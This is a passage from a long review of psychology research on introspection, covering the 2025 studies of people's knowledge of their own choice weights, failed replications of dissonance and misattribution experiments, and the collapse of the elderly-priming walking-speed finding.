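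*Telling Just What We Know*, the 2025 article in the journal *Philosophy*, rejects the stocking study as a test of introspection and argues that sceptics make two mistakes. First, they confuse the decision, which people introspect, with its causes. A decision is a process in which a shopper looks, compares, hesitates and settles. The position of the stockings may affect the outcome of that process without being part of it, just as a cold draught may cause a shiver without being part of the shiver. A shopper could therefore be fully aware of her comparing and settling without knowing what made her choose one pair over another. Second, sceptics treat reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, as if it were introspection.

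The distinction is sound, and it weakens the claim that the stocking study shows introspection is untrustworthy. But it defends introspection by narrowing what introspection is expected to reveal. Most people who ask "why did you choose that?" want to know what made the difference. If introspection can't reveal that, the answer has to come from somewhere else, which is much of what Nisbett and Wilson argued.

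### Testing people who have reasons

Antony thought a fair test would be very hard to design, because the person would need to have a reason and the experimenter would need to know what it was. Research on attribute weights comes close to such a test. A person makes many decisions about cases that differ in several features, and the experimenter uses statistics to work out how much each feature counted. The person then says how much they think each one counted.

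Early studies of this kind seemed to show poor self-knowledge. Newell and Shanks cite a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, where the correlation between stated and calculated weights was only 0.34. But they suspect this was partly because of how people were asked. Experimenters calculate the weights from all of a person's decisions, while people state theirs only once, at the end. People may also use two features interchangeably. A doctor might look at either body weight or blood pressure, since they tend to go together in real patients, and then rate both as very important. If the experimenter used invented patients in whom the two were unrelated, the calculated weight for each would be moderate.

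People do better when they only have to recognise their own weights. In 2000 Clare Harries and colleagues returned to doctors who had made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients ten months earlier. They showed each doctor 12 bar charts of weights calculated from these decisions, one their own and the rest their colleagues'. The doctors picked the three charts they thought were closest to their own, and their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. Shared medical training can't easily explain this, because it would have led them all towards the same charts. However, in similar studies by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty, calculated weights predicted people's further judgements better than their stated weights did in almost every case.

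Newell and Shanks list three studies from the 1980s in which people explained their own judgements better than observers did, and they conclude that Nisbett and Wilson's claim that the two do equally well was far too strong. But the evidence was mixed, because Wilson's 1982 study of daily moods had found rough equality.

### The 2025 experiments

The most thorough test so far is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. Morris, Carlson and colleagues thought earlier studies had misjudged people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone decides in the same way. They ran three studies in which people made choices and two in which other people watched, with 1,144 participants in all. AI researchers have since adapted the task for language models.

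In the first two studies, participants chose between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described both homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Participants made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one. In one study everyone saw the same pairs of homes, and in the other each person saw a different set. In the third study, participants chose between real films, described by attributes such as the quality of the plot, dialogue and cinematography, and had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen.

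The researchers then asked participants how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had combined the attributes into a choice. The textbook method is to score each option by multiplying each attribute's value by its weight and adding up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the home's value on an attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is that attribute's weight, which is negative if the person dislikes the attribute. In the model, people usually choose the home with the higher score, but they choose the lower-scoring home more often when the scores are close.

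Many people use shortcuts instead. They may look at only one attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or consider which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Some shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the textbook one. Suppose a person gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.3 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen.

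| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 0.415 | 0.405 | A, barely |
| Size only | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Equal weights | 0.7 | 1.2 | B |
| Which home is better on each attribute | 0.75 | 0.20 | A, clearly |

It is hard to tell from one choice which method a person used, so the researchers fitted all six methods to each person's 100 choices and estimated the weights and the probability of each method. They checked this procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real participants used the textbook method. An experimenter who assumed they all did would have compared many people's reports with the wrong weights.

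For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. They also checked whether the person had correctly reported using or not using each of the three shortcuts. Someone guessing would get all three right about one time in six.

| Study | People | Average correlation for weights | Fully correct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 35% |
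| Homes, different pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 47% |

The errors in people's reported weights were also modest. On a scale from −1 to 1, reported weights differed from fitted ones by an average of 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. The correlations alone don't show this, because they could be high even if people exaggerated all their weights.

People described their method less accurately. Most participants got at least one shortcut wrong, though they did two to three times as well as chance. Individuals varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained why. Scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight didn't predict accuracy, so people who feel they know their own minds well are apparently no better at this task than anyone else.

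The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the home studies. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. But the experts' average prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right. Their mistake about the weights suggests that specialists had come to expect less self-knowledge than people showed here, though it doesn't make the finding any more likely to be true.

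### Why the task may have been easy

The setting favoured accurate reports in several ways. The table listed every attribute that the researchers later asked about, so participants never had to discover what might have influenced them. Clara had no such list in the supermarket to prompt her to consider the accordion. The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would be asked about it later. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when they are less explicit, and that people may be less willing or able to report a social bias than a preference for large kitchens.

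The exclusions may also have improved the results. The researchers recruited 1,500 people for the five studies and dropped about a quarter of them, including those who misunderstood the questions, paid little attention or gave incoherent answers about which attributes they liked. This makes sense for testing whether people can report their weights, but the averages describe attentive people who understood the task. A less careful group would probably do worse.

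A more specific worry is that many people had little to report. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, and anyone who chose only by size and said so got a perfect correlation. Excluding everyone who used a single attribute lowered the average correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, where just 15% had used one attribute. The remaining participants might have been reporting only which attributes they had ignored, so the researchers recalculated the correlations using each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. The film result weakened most, but people still knew something about the relative importance of the attributes they cared about.

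The long task may have led people to use simple methods. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) warn that making more than 100 choices is tiring and may lead people to rely on one attribute when they normally wouldn't. Their own method needs only about a dozen. In their first study, participants made 14 choices among sets of three homes described by six attributes, reported how much weight they gave each attribute, and repeated the task a day or two later. Scores for how well they knew their own weights were reasonably stable. In another of their studies, people who knew their weights better were also more satisfied with their choices. Repeating the 2025 experiments with a similarly short task would show how much of the accuracy depended on people simplifying their decisions.

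### What choosers knew that observers did not

Nisbett and Wilson could reply that they always said people would give accurate reports when the real causes were easy to notice and plausible, as every attribute in the table was. A renter who says that size mattered may be repeating what everyone knows about homes.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because Nisbett and Wilson's third condition for accuracy was that there should be few plausible causes that had no effect. The 2025 task did not meet this condition. All nine attributes were sensible reasons for choosing a home, so someone who chose only by size could have wrongly cited any of the other eight. If people were just naming plausible reasons, we would expect them to credit many attributes they had ignored. General beliefs about homes also can't explain why people who weighted the attributes differently gave correspondingly different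 reports.

Someone could still get these differences right without introspection, by noticing that they kept picking the larger home. The two observer studies tested this. Morris and colleagues paired each observer with one person from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw the same 100 pairs of options and, after seven seconds, learned which one the other person had chosen. Observers had to click on that choice, to keep them paying attention. They then answered the same questions about the other person's weights and method. Unlike the original choosers, they were paid a bonus for accuracy.

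The observers did worse, with an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes, compared with the choosers' 0.80, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. For homes, the choosers' reported weights explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did, and for films about five times as much. Choosers were also 24 to 35% more likely to report the fully correct method, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

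The two views make different predictions about this comparison. A high correlation alone is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's view, and they found one themselves for the intelligence ratings in their job-applicant study. But they expected observers to do just as well, even with only a general description of the situation. Morris's observers had far more information than that, and the choosers still did better. By Nisbett and Wilson's own test, the choosers were aware of how they had made their choices.

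The observers' result also shows how accurate people can be without introspection. For homes, paid strangers came close to the choosers' accuracy. The film choices are better evidence for self-knowledge because the gap between choosers and observers was wider, even though choosers were less accurate about films than about homes.

It is less clear that introspection produced the choosers' advantage, because they might have inferred their reasons from other things they knew about themselves. A woman who has lived on a busy road may remember hating it and conclude that traffic must have mattered to her. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for private knowledge of this kind. In their example, a man who knows he hates being slapped on the back by strangers can explain his annoyance better than an observer can. They called this knowledge of content, as opposed to process, and thought it would rarely give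 people much of an advantage.

Morris and colleagues doubt that such memories explain their results. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age, race and gender. These checks are fairly weak, because two people of the same age and background may feel differently about traffic, and someone can know that they hate it without having rented many homes. The researchers say that their data do not rule out explanations that don't involve introspection.

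In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson suggested a more direct check, which was to ask people for their weights before they see any of the cases. If those answers matched the fitted weights as well as the later reports did, people could be reporting preferences they already knew about, without having observed themselves choosing. The 2025 studies did not include this comparison. Morris and colleagues also propose changing how people choose in a way they could not predict, for instance with a subtle visual cue, and seeing whether they can report the change. Accurate reports would then be hard to explain by prior knowledge.

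Even if prior knowledge fully explained the result, it would still be a problem for the popular version of Nisbett and Wilson's view. Suppose a person who knows she cares about size chooses something by its size and says, "I chose it because it was big." Her explanation is true, and an observer would have been less likely to give it. She has not confabulated, however she came to know it. The 1977 position would be reduced to the narrower claim that she has no direct view of the process that turned her preference into a choice.

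### Biases, and what still needs repeating

The 2025 task left out the sort of hidden influence that made the classic experiments famous, but some of the same researchers have begun to study it. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people a series of tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, then asked whether and how each bias had affected them. The biases included the halo effect, which Nisbett and Wilson had studied in their lecturer experiment, and anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. The correlation between reported and actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly accurate.

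These correlations are much lower than those for homes, and reports this accurate would account for only 9 to 20% of the variation in how strongly the biases affected people. But they are more directly relevant to the 1977 argument. Nisbett and Wilson had listed anchoring among the influences that people should be especially unaware of. They also argued that halo effects would not exist if people knew about them, because people would correct for them. Many participants in the new study apparently knew about an influence and showed it anyway, although some may have recognised it only when the experimenters asked. The study also had no observers for comparison, so it can't show whether people detected the bias in themselves or guessed that they were the type to fall for it.

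No independent team seems to have published a replication of the home and film experiments. The second home study repeated the first with new pairs of homes, and the film study applied the idea to a different kind of choice, but the same researchers ran all of them on the same online platform. The observer comparison most needs outside replication, because the case for privileged self-knowledge depends on it and the researchers ran it only once for each kind of choice.

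## Were the hidden influences real? Dissonance and misattribution

Before describing their own experiments with stockings and word pairs, Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which other social psychologists had got people to endure more pain, approach a snake or fall asleep sooner by changing their beliefs about their situation. The participants' behaviour changed, but what they said about their feelings often didn't. Pain, fear and sleep matter more to people than stockings do, so these experiments made hidden influences look powerful as well as common.

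Most of the experimenters worked from one of two theories. In Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict, as when someone thinks "this is unpleasant" and also "I agreed to it for no good reason". They relieve it by changing one of the thoughts. Attribution theorists held that people look for the causes of their own feelings and act on whatever cause they settle on. Psychologists call it misattribution when people settle on the wrong cause.

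### Shocks, snakes and sleeping pills

In 1969 Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to go through it again. They told some participants that the research was very important and that nothing could be learned without the shocks, but gave others little reason beyond the experimenter's curiosity. According to dissonance theory, people who agree for a poor reason should decide that the shocks aren't so bad. The participants given little reason learned faster the second time, and their skin showed a weaker electrical response to the shocks. But they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the other group did. When Zimbardo pointed out how much faster they had learned, a typical reply was "I guess maybe you turned the shock down."

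Stuart Valins and Alice Ray (1967) played a rhythmic sound to people who were afraid of snakes and told them it was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but never when a slide showed a snake. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sound but thought it was irrelevant noise. Valins and Ray proposed that the participants had inferred that snakes didn't frighten them much. But when the experimenters asked them directly how much they feared snakes, their answers showed no sign of this inference.

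Michael Storms and Nisbett (1970) had insomniacs take a placebo before bed on two nights, after two nights without one. They told some that the pill would make them alert and speed up their heart, expecting them to blame the pill for their restlessness, worry less and fall asleep sooner. They told others that the pill would relax them, expecting those who were still restless to conclude that they must be very upset. People with the "arousal" pill reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, and those with the "relaxation" pill reported taking 42% longer. In interviews, they attributed the change to an exam that was now over, or trouble with a roommate or girlfriend. Almost all insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it.

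The insomnia study fits the pattern of changed behaviour and unchanged reports less well than the other two. Only the participants timed their sleep, so the supposed behaviour was also a self-report.

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) tested whether people notice a change in their own opinion. Their participants wrote essays against their own views. Those whose opinions moved towards the essay then had to say what they had thought a week earlier, and they gave their new opinion as their old one. Control participants recalled their earlier opinions accurately, but their opinions hadn't changed, so they could have done this without better memories, by repeating their current view.

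George Goethals and Richard Reckman found something similar in 1973 when they studied high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. They put students who shared an opinion into small groups, where a student working for the experimenters argued against it. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing. None of the students said the discussion had changed their mind.

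### The early replications

Other psychologists soon failed to replicate the insomnia result. Kellogg and Baron (1975), in *Attribution theory, insomnia, and the reverse placebo effect*, tested 42 insomniacs with what they considered a more accurate measure of sleep. People who took the "arousal" pill under roughly the original instructions showed an ordinary placebo reaction, the opposite of what Storms and Nisbett had reported. Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio (1976), in *The power of suggestion*, expected to reproduce the original effect in 48 insomniacs, at least when they described the pill as affecting arousal and not sleep. Instead, people responded in the direction of the suggestion, whichever description they heard. Hefler and Lisman reported another failed replication in 1978.

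If a pill with a stimulating reputation tends to keep people awake, the participants in the original interviews who fell asleep sooner probably did so for some other reason, and the end of an exam is a plausible one. Some of their explanations still look doubtful. Several said they usually slept better later in the week, but the control group slept no better on the later nights.

*Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior*, a partial replication of Valins and Ray's snake experiment, repeated the original two conditions and added one group that received no treatment and another that was led to believe that snakes did affect them. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear. The researchers also interviewed the participants, and attributed the failure to people not using the false heartbeat to reconsider how afraid they were.

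Borkovec and Glasgow (1973), in *Boundary conditions of false heart-rate feedback effects on avoidance behavior*, tried to explain the conflicting results. Among 48 women who feared snakes, the false heartbeat made a difference only for those who had not faced a snake in an earlier test. Borkovec and Glasgow had predicted this, which makes the result more credible, but each of their four groups had only about 12 women. The influence may be real for people who have no recent experience of their own fear to rely on. It is weaker and more conditional than Nisbett and Wilson's readers would have pictured.

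Within a few years, Wilson himself was cautious about this research. In *Improving the Academic Performance of College Freshmen*, Wilson and Linville (1982) reviewed attempts to help people by changing what they blamed for their problems. They wrote that few experiments had succeeded, that the insomnia study was controversial, and that the method's effectiveness was "far from proven".

### The 2024 test of induced compliance

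Dissonance research went much longer without a large replication. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the kind of procedure Bem and McConnell had used, in which people write against their own opinion. In the usual version, the experimenter reminds some participants that they can refuse and simply tells others to write. People who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their opinion more.

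Vaidis and his team based their registered replication report on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had 30 participants and found a very large effect (d = 2.40). They kept its main design but fixed several weaknesses, so their study was not a strictly close replication. They recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and analysed 3,822 after exclusions. At most universities, two groups of students had to argue for higher tuition fees, supposedly to inform a committee that was considering an increase. A third group wrote about other policies a committee might consider. Most students had also given their opinion of the fee increase in a survey at least a week earlier.

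| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, simply told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

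The reminder made students feel freer (d = 0.77) but had no detectable effect on their opinion of the policy (d = −0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.04, so the data are hard to reconcile even with the small effect of 0.2 that the team had planned for. Two earlier meta-analyses had put the effect of induced compliance at 0.81 and 0.51. Results did not vary significantly between laboratories, and leaving out students who ignored the instructions made no difference.

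Writing the essay did change opinions a little. Students who argued for the policy and felt free to refuse ended up more favourable than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26), and their opinions had also moved more since the survey (d = 0.31). The change might come from dissonance that doesn't depend on choice, or students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But those who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, which one would not expect if discomfort had driven the change.

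### Did everyone feel too free?

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have long worked on dissonance, objected that students in the "no choice" group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If they felt moderately free, they may have felt dissonance too, which would explain why both groups of essay writers shifted by about a point. The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the essays were too long, that an unrelated task beforehand had weakened the effect, and that students blamed their discomfort on the pandemic.

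Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that participants in nine earlier studies had felt even freer in the low-choice condition, yet the researchers had interpreted their results as supporting the theory. This answer is weakened by its reliance on the same small studies that the replication team distrusts. A better reply is that the two groups still differed by two points in how free they felt. The objection works only if a moderate sense of freedom has the same effect as a strong one, and the theory has never settled whether it does.

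Another group of critics, Pauer and colleagues, reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer changed their opinions more. This suggests that choice has a gradual effect, which fits poorly with the idea that it works like a switch. The finding is also only a correlation. As Sleegers and colleagues say, students with strong views on fees may have felt less free and also been less likely to change their opinions.

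A preprint, *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?*, criticizes the team for never mentioning a pilot of the study. The team had pretested 15 essay topics, and their check on perceived choice showed that students had taken in the reminder, but neither was a trial run of the whole procedure.

A third commentary, by Cyrus-Lai and colleagues, was more sympathetic to the replication. Discussing what to conclude when a classic finding fails to replicate, they noted that the results of failed replications usually vary little between sites and that researchers' eminence doesn't predict success. Both points make it harder to blame the failure on the setting or the experimenters.

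The replication team accept that they haven't disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance. They also can't rule out the complaint about perceived choice. They looked up 104 earlier studies that used the same kind of essay and choice manipulation. None was preregistered, and the median study had 13.5 people per condition. A study needs 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, which is typical for social psychology. With 13 or 14, the chance is about 20%. When samples this small produce one published success after another, many failures have probably gone unpublished.

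### When "it didn't affect me" is true

Suppose a student named Marta argues for higher fees after an experimenter reminds her that she can refuse. Afterwards she rates the increase one point more favourably. The experimenter asks whether being free to refuse affected her opinion, and she says no.

If the theory is right, Marta is overlooking something that changed her mind. But if the freedom to refuse has no effect, her denial is true, just as Clara's would be if the accordion had not affected her choice of wine. In that case, an experimenter who trusts the theory will wrongly count Marta's answer, and the same answer from any other participant, as a failure of self-knowledge.

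Nisbett and Wilson anticipated part of this. They wrote that their doubts about self-report would remain even if psychologists were wrong about the process behind these results, because something about the manipulation must have caused the difference between the groups, and participants never mentioned it. This is a good defence against a rival explanation of a real effect, but it doesn't help if the difference came from chance and selective publication.

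Marta's correct answer doesn't show that she introspected. She may have said no because the freedom to refuse sounds like a silly reason to favour higher fees. The reminder could also have made some students more favourable and others less so, giving an average effect of zero, although there is no sign of this in the 2024 data.

Marta could be overlooking a real influence if she also says that writing the essay had no effect on her. On average, only about half of an essay writer's one-point shift came from arguing for the policy, since students who wrote about other policies also became half a point more favourable. We can't tell from the 2024 study how often students overlooked this influence, because the researchers asked them what they thought the study was about but didn't ask what had changed their opinion.

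In the replications of the insomnia experiment, the "arousal" pill did affect people, but it made their sleep worse rather than better. A participant who slept badly after taking it and said the pill had nothing to do with it would probably be wrong. But the people Nisbett and Wilson described had slept better after taking it. If the pill had any effect on them, it probably made it harder for them to sleep, so they were right not to credit it for the improvement.

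### What a missing difference proves

Nisbett and Wilson also relied on evidence that doesn't require anyone to explain their behaviour. By their own list, the groups in 21 of the 31 experiments they reviewed behaved differently but did not differ significantly in how they described their feelings.

A nonsignificant difference in self-reported feelings is a poor basis for concluding that people were unaware of how they felt. In an experiment with 14 people per group, about the size of the median dissonance study, a difference has to reach roughly d = 0.78 to be significant. If the groups differ by 0.9 in behaviour and 0.5 in self-reported fear, only the behavioural difference is significant. But the gap between the two is only 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.53 if the measures are uncorrelated, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that behaviour changed more than feelings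 did.

The other ten experiments on the list also fit poorly with Nisbett and Wilson's view. If the manipulations never affected what people said, only one or two of the 31 experiments should have found a difference in self-reports by chance. We would expect about ten to find one if every experiment had 14 people per group and the manipulation had a moderate effect on self-reports (d = 0.6). This comparison is rough, because the real experiments varied in size and journals may have preferred positive results. But the list fits the idea that people often could report the change and the studies were too small to detect it.

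Selective publication could have added to the contrast between behaviour and self-reports. If journals accepted these papers because of a striking effect on behaviour, the behavioural results would be inflated more than the verbal ones. Some experiments would then show a change in behaviour but not in self-reports, even though the manipulation had affected neither.

Nisbett and Wilson also argued that the people whose behaviour changed most were not the ones who reported the greatest change in feeling. They could find or obtain the correlation between the two changes for only five experiments, and in all five it was close to zero. That is suggestive, but with 20 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.4, positive or negative.

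In the large 2024 sample, students accurately reported how much freedom the experimenter had given them. Those who argued against their own views also said they felt more conflicted than those who didn't (d ≈ 0.6). An experiment with 14 people per group would have missed a difference of that size about two times in three.

A more convincing way to separate behaviour from self-report is to change each without the other. Wilson and Linville describe an experiment that Wilson and two colleagues published in 1981, in which people who received a reward for playing with a puzzle later played with it less. They said they liked it less only if the experimenters had first asked them to think about why they had played. Thinking about reasons changed what people said but not what they did. Because self-reports changed in one condition, an insensitive questionnaire is a less likely explanation for the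 lack of change in the other. The experiment would still need a large independent replication before it could count as strong evidence.

### What the 1977 argument keeps

The claim that people construct their explanations is only slightly weakened, because it depends mainly on comparing those explanations with outsiders' guesses. There is also still evidence that people miss what influenced a particular answer. It comes from Maier's two-cord puzzle and the word-pair study, which don't depend on dissonance or misattribution and where the influence is more credible.

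Nisbett and Wilson also cited research on stimuli that people don't consciously register. In 1975 W. R. Wilson played tones into one ear while people followed a voice in the other. They later couldn't tell the earlier tones from new ones, but they liked the earlier ones better. If the result is sound, they couldn't have named having heard them before as the reason for their preference. But the result has the same weakness as the missing differences, since a small study can easily miss recognition that is slightly better than chance.

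The argument now has much less evidence that unnoticed influences control important behaviour, because most of that evidence came from the experiments on pain, fear and sleep. The 2024 study bears only indirectly on Zimbardo's shock experiment, since it measured opinions rather than pain, but the insomnia and snake results are doubtful regardless of that study.

The claim that people don't notice their own opinions changing is better supported than the claim about choice. Goethals and Reckman changed students' minds by open argument, which is a much more believable influence than reminding people that they may refuse. Bem and McConnell's result is less secure because they had only 48 participants in three conditions. Adding one question to the 2024 procedure would provide a large test. Arguing for higher fees did shift students' opinions, and the researchers had recorded their earlier answers,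 so they could have asked the students to recall those answers.

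## Were the hidden influences real? Social priming

When Nisbett and Wilson used "ocean-moon" to make students think of Tide, they relied on something close to semantic priming, in which one word makes related words come to mind more easily. Someone who has just read "nurse" recognises "doctor" faster than someone who has just read "cat". The usual explanation is that related words have strong links in memory, so activating one partly activates the others. Researchers have studied this effect for nearly 50 years, and *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) found it again with 25,163 people in 19 languages.

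Social priming is the claimed effect of incidental cues on later judgement or behaviour. It adds a step to ordinary semantic priming, in which reading about old age should bring the idea of slowness to mind. Having that idea in mind should then make the reader walk more slowly. Psychologists who proposed this step drew on William James, who wrote in 1890 that merely thinking of a movement makes a person more inclined to perform it. They argued that the mental representations people use to recognise a kind of behaviour are closely connected to those they use to produce it, so activating one can set off the other.

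### Slow walkers and professors

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) reported the best-known example in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*. They told 30 New York University students that the study was about language ability, and asked them to make a four-word sentence from each of 30 sets of five jumbled words. Half of the students got words that suggest old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "retired", but none of the words referred to slowness. The other half got neutral words such as "thirsty" and "clean".

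As each student left for the lift, a researcher with a hidden stopwatch timed the first 9.75 metres of the walk. Students who had worked with the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. A repeat with 30 new students gave 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. These effects are very large for such a slight cue. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack puts them at d = 1.04 and 0.79 in *Elderly Priming*, a post on Replication Index, his blog about failed replications.

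In another of their experiments, 34 students unscrambled words about rudeness, politeness or neither, and then had to wait while the experimenter talked to someone else. Those given words about rudeness interrupted soonest, although 21 of the 34 never interrupted in the ten minutes allowed. In a third experiment, a screen flashed either the faces of young Black men or white faces at 41 students who were not African American, too briefly for them to notice. The students shown Black faces reacted with more hostility to an apparent computer failure than those shown white faces.

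Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg extended the idea from manners and movement to mental performance in *The relation between perception and behavior* (1998). In four experiments, people thought about professors, soccer hooligans, intelligence or stupidity and then took a seemingly unrelated general-knowledge quiz. People who had thought about professors did 13% better than those who had thought about hooligans. Longer priming produced larger effects.

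### What the participants said about it

Bargh and colleagues caught up with the walkers near the lift and asked informally whether the word task might have affected them. None of them thought so, or had noticed that the words related to old age. The researchers then gave the task to 19 other students, who did no walking, and asked them increasingly specific questions. Only one saw a connection with old age, and that student could not guess how it might affect behaviour.

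The figure of one in 19 is weak evidence that few people noticed the old-age words, because the researchers had divided these students between the two word lists and only nine or ten of them saw any such words. When one person in a sample of ten notices, the true proportion could easily be above 40%. However, Bargh and colleagues did not think it mattered much whether people noticed the words. They claimed that people did not realise the words could influence them.

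Other writers soon used the experiments to question whether people know why they act. *How social perception can automatically influence behavior* (2004) opens with that question and answers it with a review of priming research. Daniel Kahneman featured priming prominently in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The experiments were ideal examples for anyone who believed that people make up their reasons, because the influence seemed large, it was too odd to guess, and the participants denied it.

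### Infrared beams and experimenters' expectations

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking study with 120 students in Brussels, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had worked with old-age words took 6.27 seconds, and the others took 6.39. The difference was well within what chance would produce, and it was in the opposite direction to the original finding.

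Doyen and colleagues also questioned people more thoroughly than Bargh had. Only 4 of the 60 students given old-age words said that the sentences had to do with old people. But when the researchers showed this group pictures of an athlete, an Arab, a disabled person and an old person, and asked which the sentences might have been about, they picked the old person more often than expected by chance. Some of them had evidently noticed the theme without mentioning it, and Bargh's informal questions would probably have missed them. Of all the students, 96% saw no link between the sentences and their walking. They were right, since the words had made no measurable difference to their speed, just as Marta was right about her freedom to refuse the essay.

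The researchers had noticed that a glance at the word list was enough to tell which group a student was in, so they wondered whether experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten new experimenters and told five that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other five that they would make people walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The researchers let the experimenters see who had which words and asked them to time the walks by hand as well, on the pretext that the sensors were unreliable. Fifty students took part.

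| What the experimenter expected of the old-age group | Words | Sensors (seconds) | Stopwatch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Old age | 6.95 | 7.25 |
| Slower walking | Neutral | 6.52 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Old age | 6.07 | 5.80 |
| Faster walking | Neutral | 6.01 | 6.43 |

The sensors measured slower walking in people given the old-age words only when the experimenter expected it. Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded it on their stopwatches, but the sensors showed no such difference, so the apparent speedup came from timing errors.

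Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words do have an effect when something in the surroundings, such as the experimenter's manner, also suggests slowness. The data don't establish this, because the experimenters knew which students had the old-age words and may have slowed them by treating them differently, without the words having any effect. The experimenters' expectations also seemed to affect all the students. Those tested by experimenters who expected slowness averaged 6.75 seconds, and the rest averaged 6.04. But with only five experimenters in each group, a couple of naturally unhurried experimenters could account for much of that gap.

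We also can't conclude that expectations explain the 1996 result. The original paper reported that the experimenter who gave out the word task had packed the tests beforehand and picked packets at random, to avoid knowing each student's group. Doyen and colleagues wrote that the paper reported no such precautions. Their larger first experiment, which failed to replicate the result, damages the original claim more than their second experiment does.

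### Bargh's reply and the earlier record

Bargh replied in a 2012 blog post that he later took down. According to Replication Index, he argued that Doyen's team had put an old-age word in every one of their 30 sets, which might make people conscious of the theme and cancel the effect. This is hard to reconcile with his own paper, which lists 28 such words for 30 sets. He also suggested that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. That is possible. Doyen's team had surveyed 80 people to choose their words, but neither team measured this association. According to Axel Cleeremans, one of Doyen's co-authors, the group then ran another replication designed to address Bargh's objections, and it also failed.

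His most persuasive point was that dozens if not hundreds of studies had found similar effects with other cues, so one failure should not count for much. But the record for walking speed itself was already poor. FORRT's page on *Automaticity of Social Behavior* lists two replications, Doyen's and one by Pashler and colleagues from 2011, and classes both as failures. Schimmack found more failures within studies published as successes. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and others compared old-age words with neutral ones and got nonsignificant effects of 0.25 and 0.29. They treated this as a side issue, because their main finding was that people walked faster if they had also made judgements about the elderly Dutch Queen Mother. Other teams reported that the words slowed only certain kinds of people, and paid little attention to the weak overall effect.

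Schimmack combined 15 tests of old-age cues reported by 2012, which measured outcomes such as walking speed and working memory. After correcting for publication bias, he got an average d of 0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.71). He estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.10 to 1.03, so Doyen's null result should not have surprised anyone who had read the earlier papers closely. In 2012, Kahneman urged the leading priming researchers to settle the matter with rigorous replications of their own. They never did so together, and others ran the large studies.

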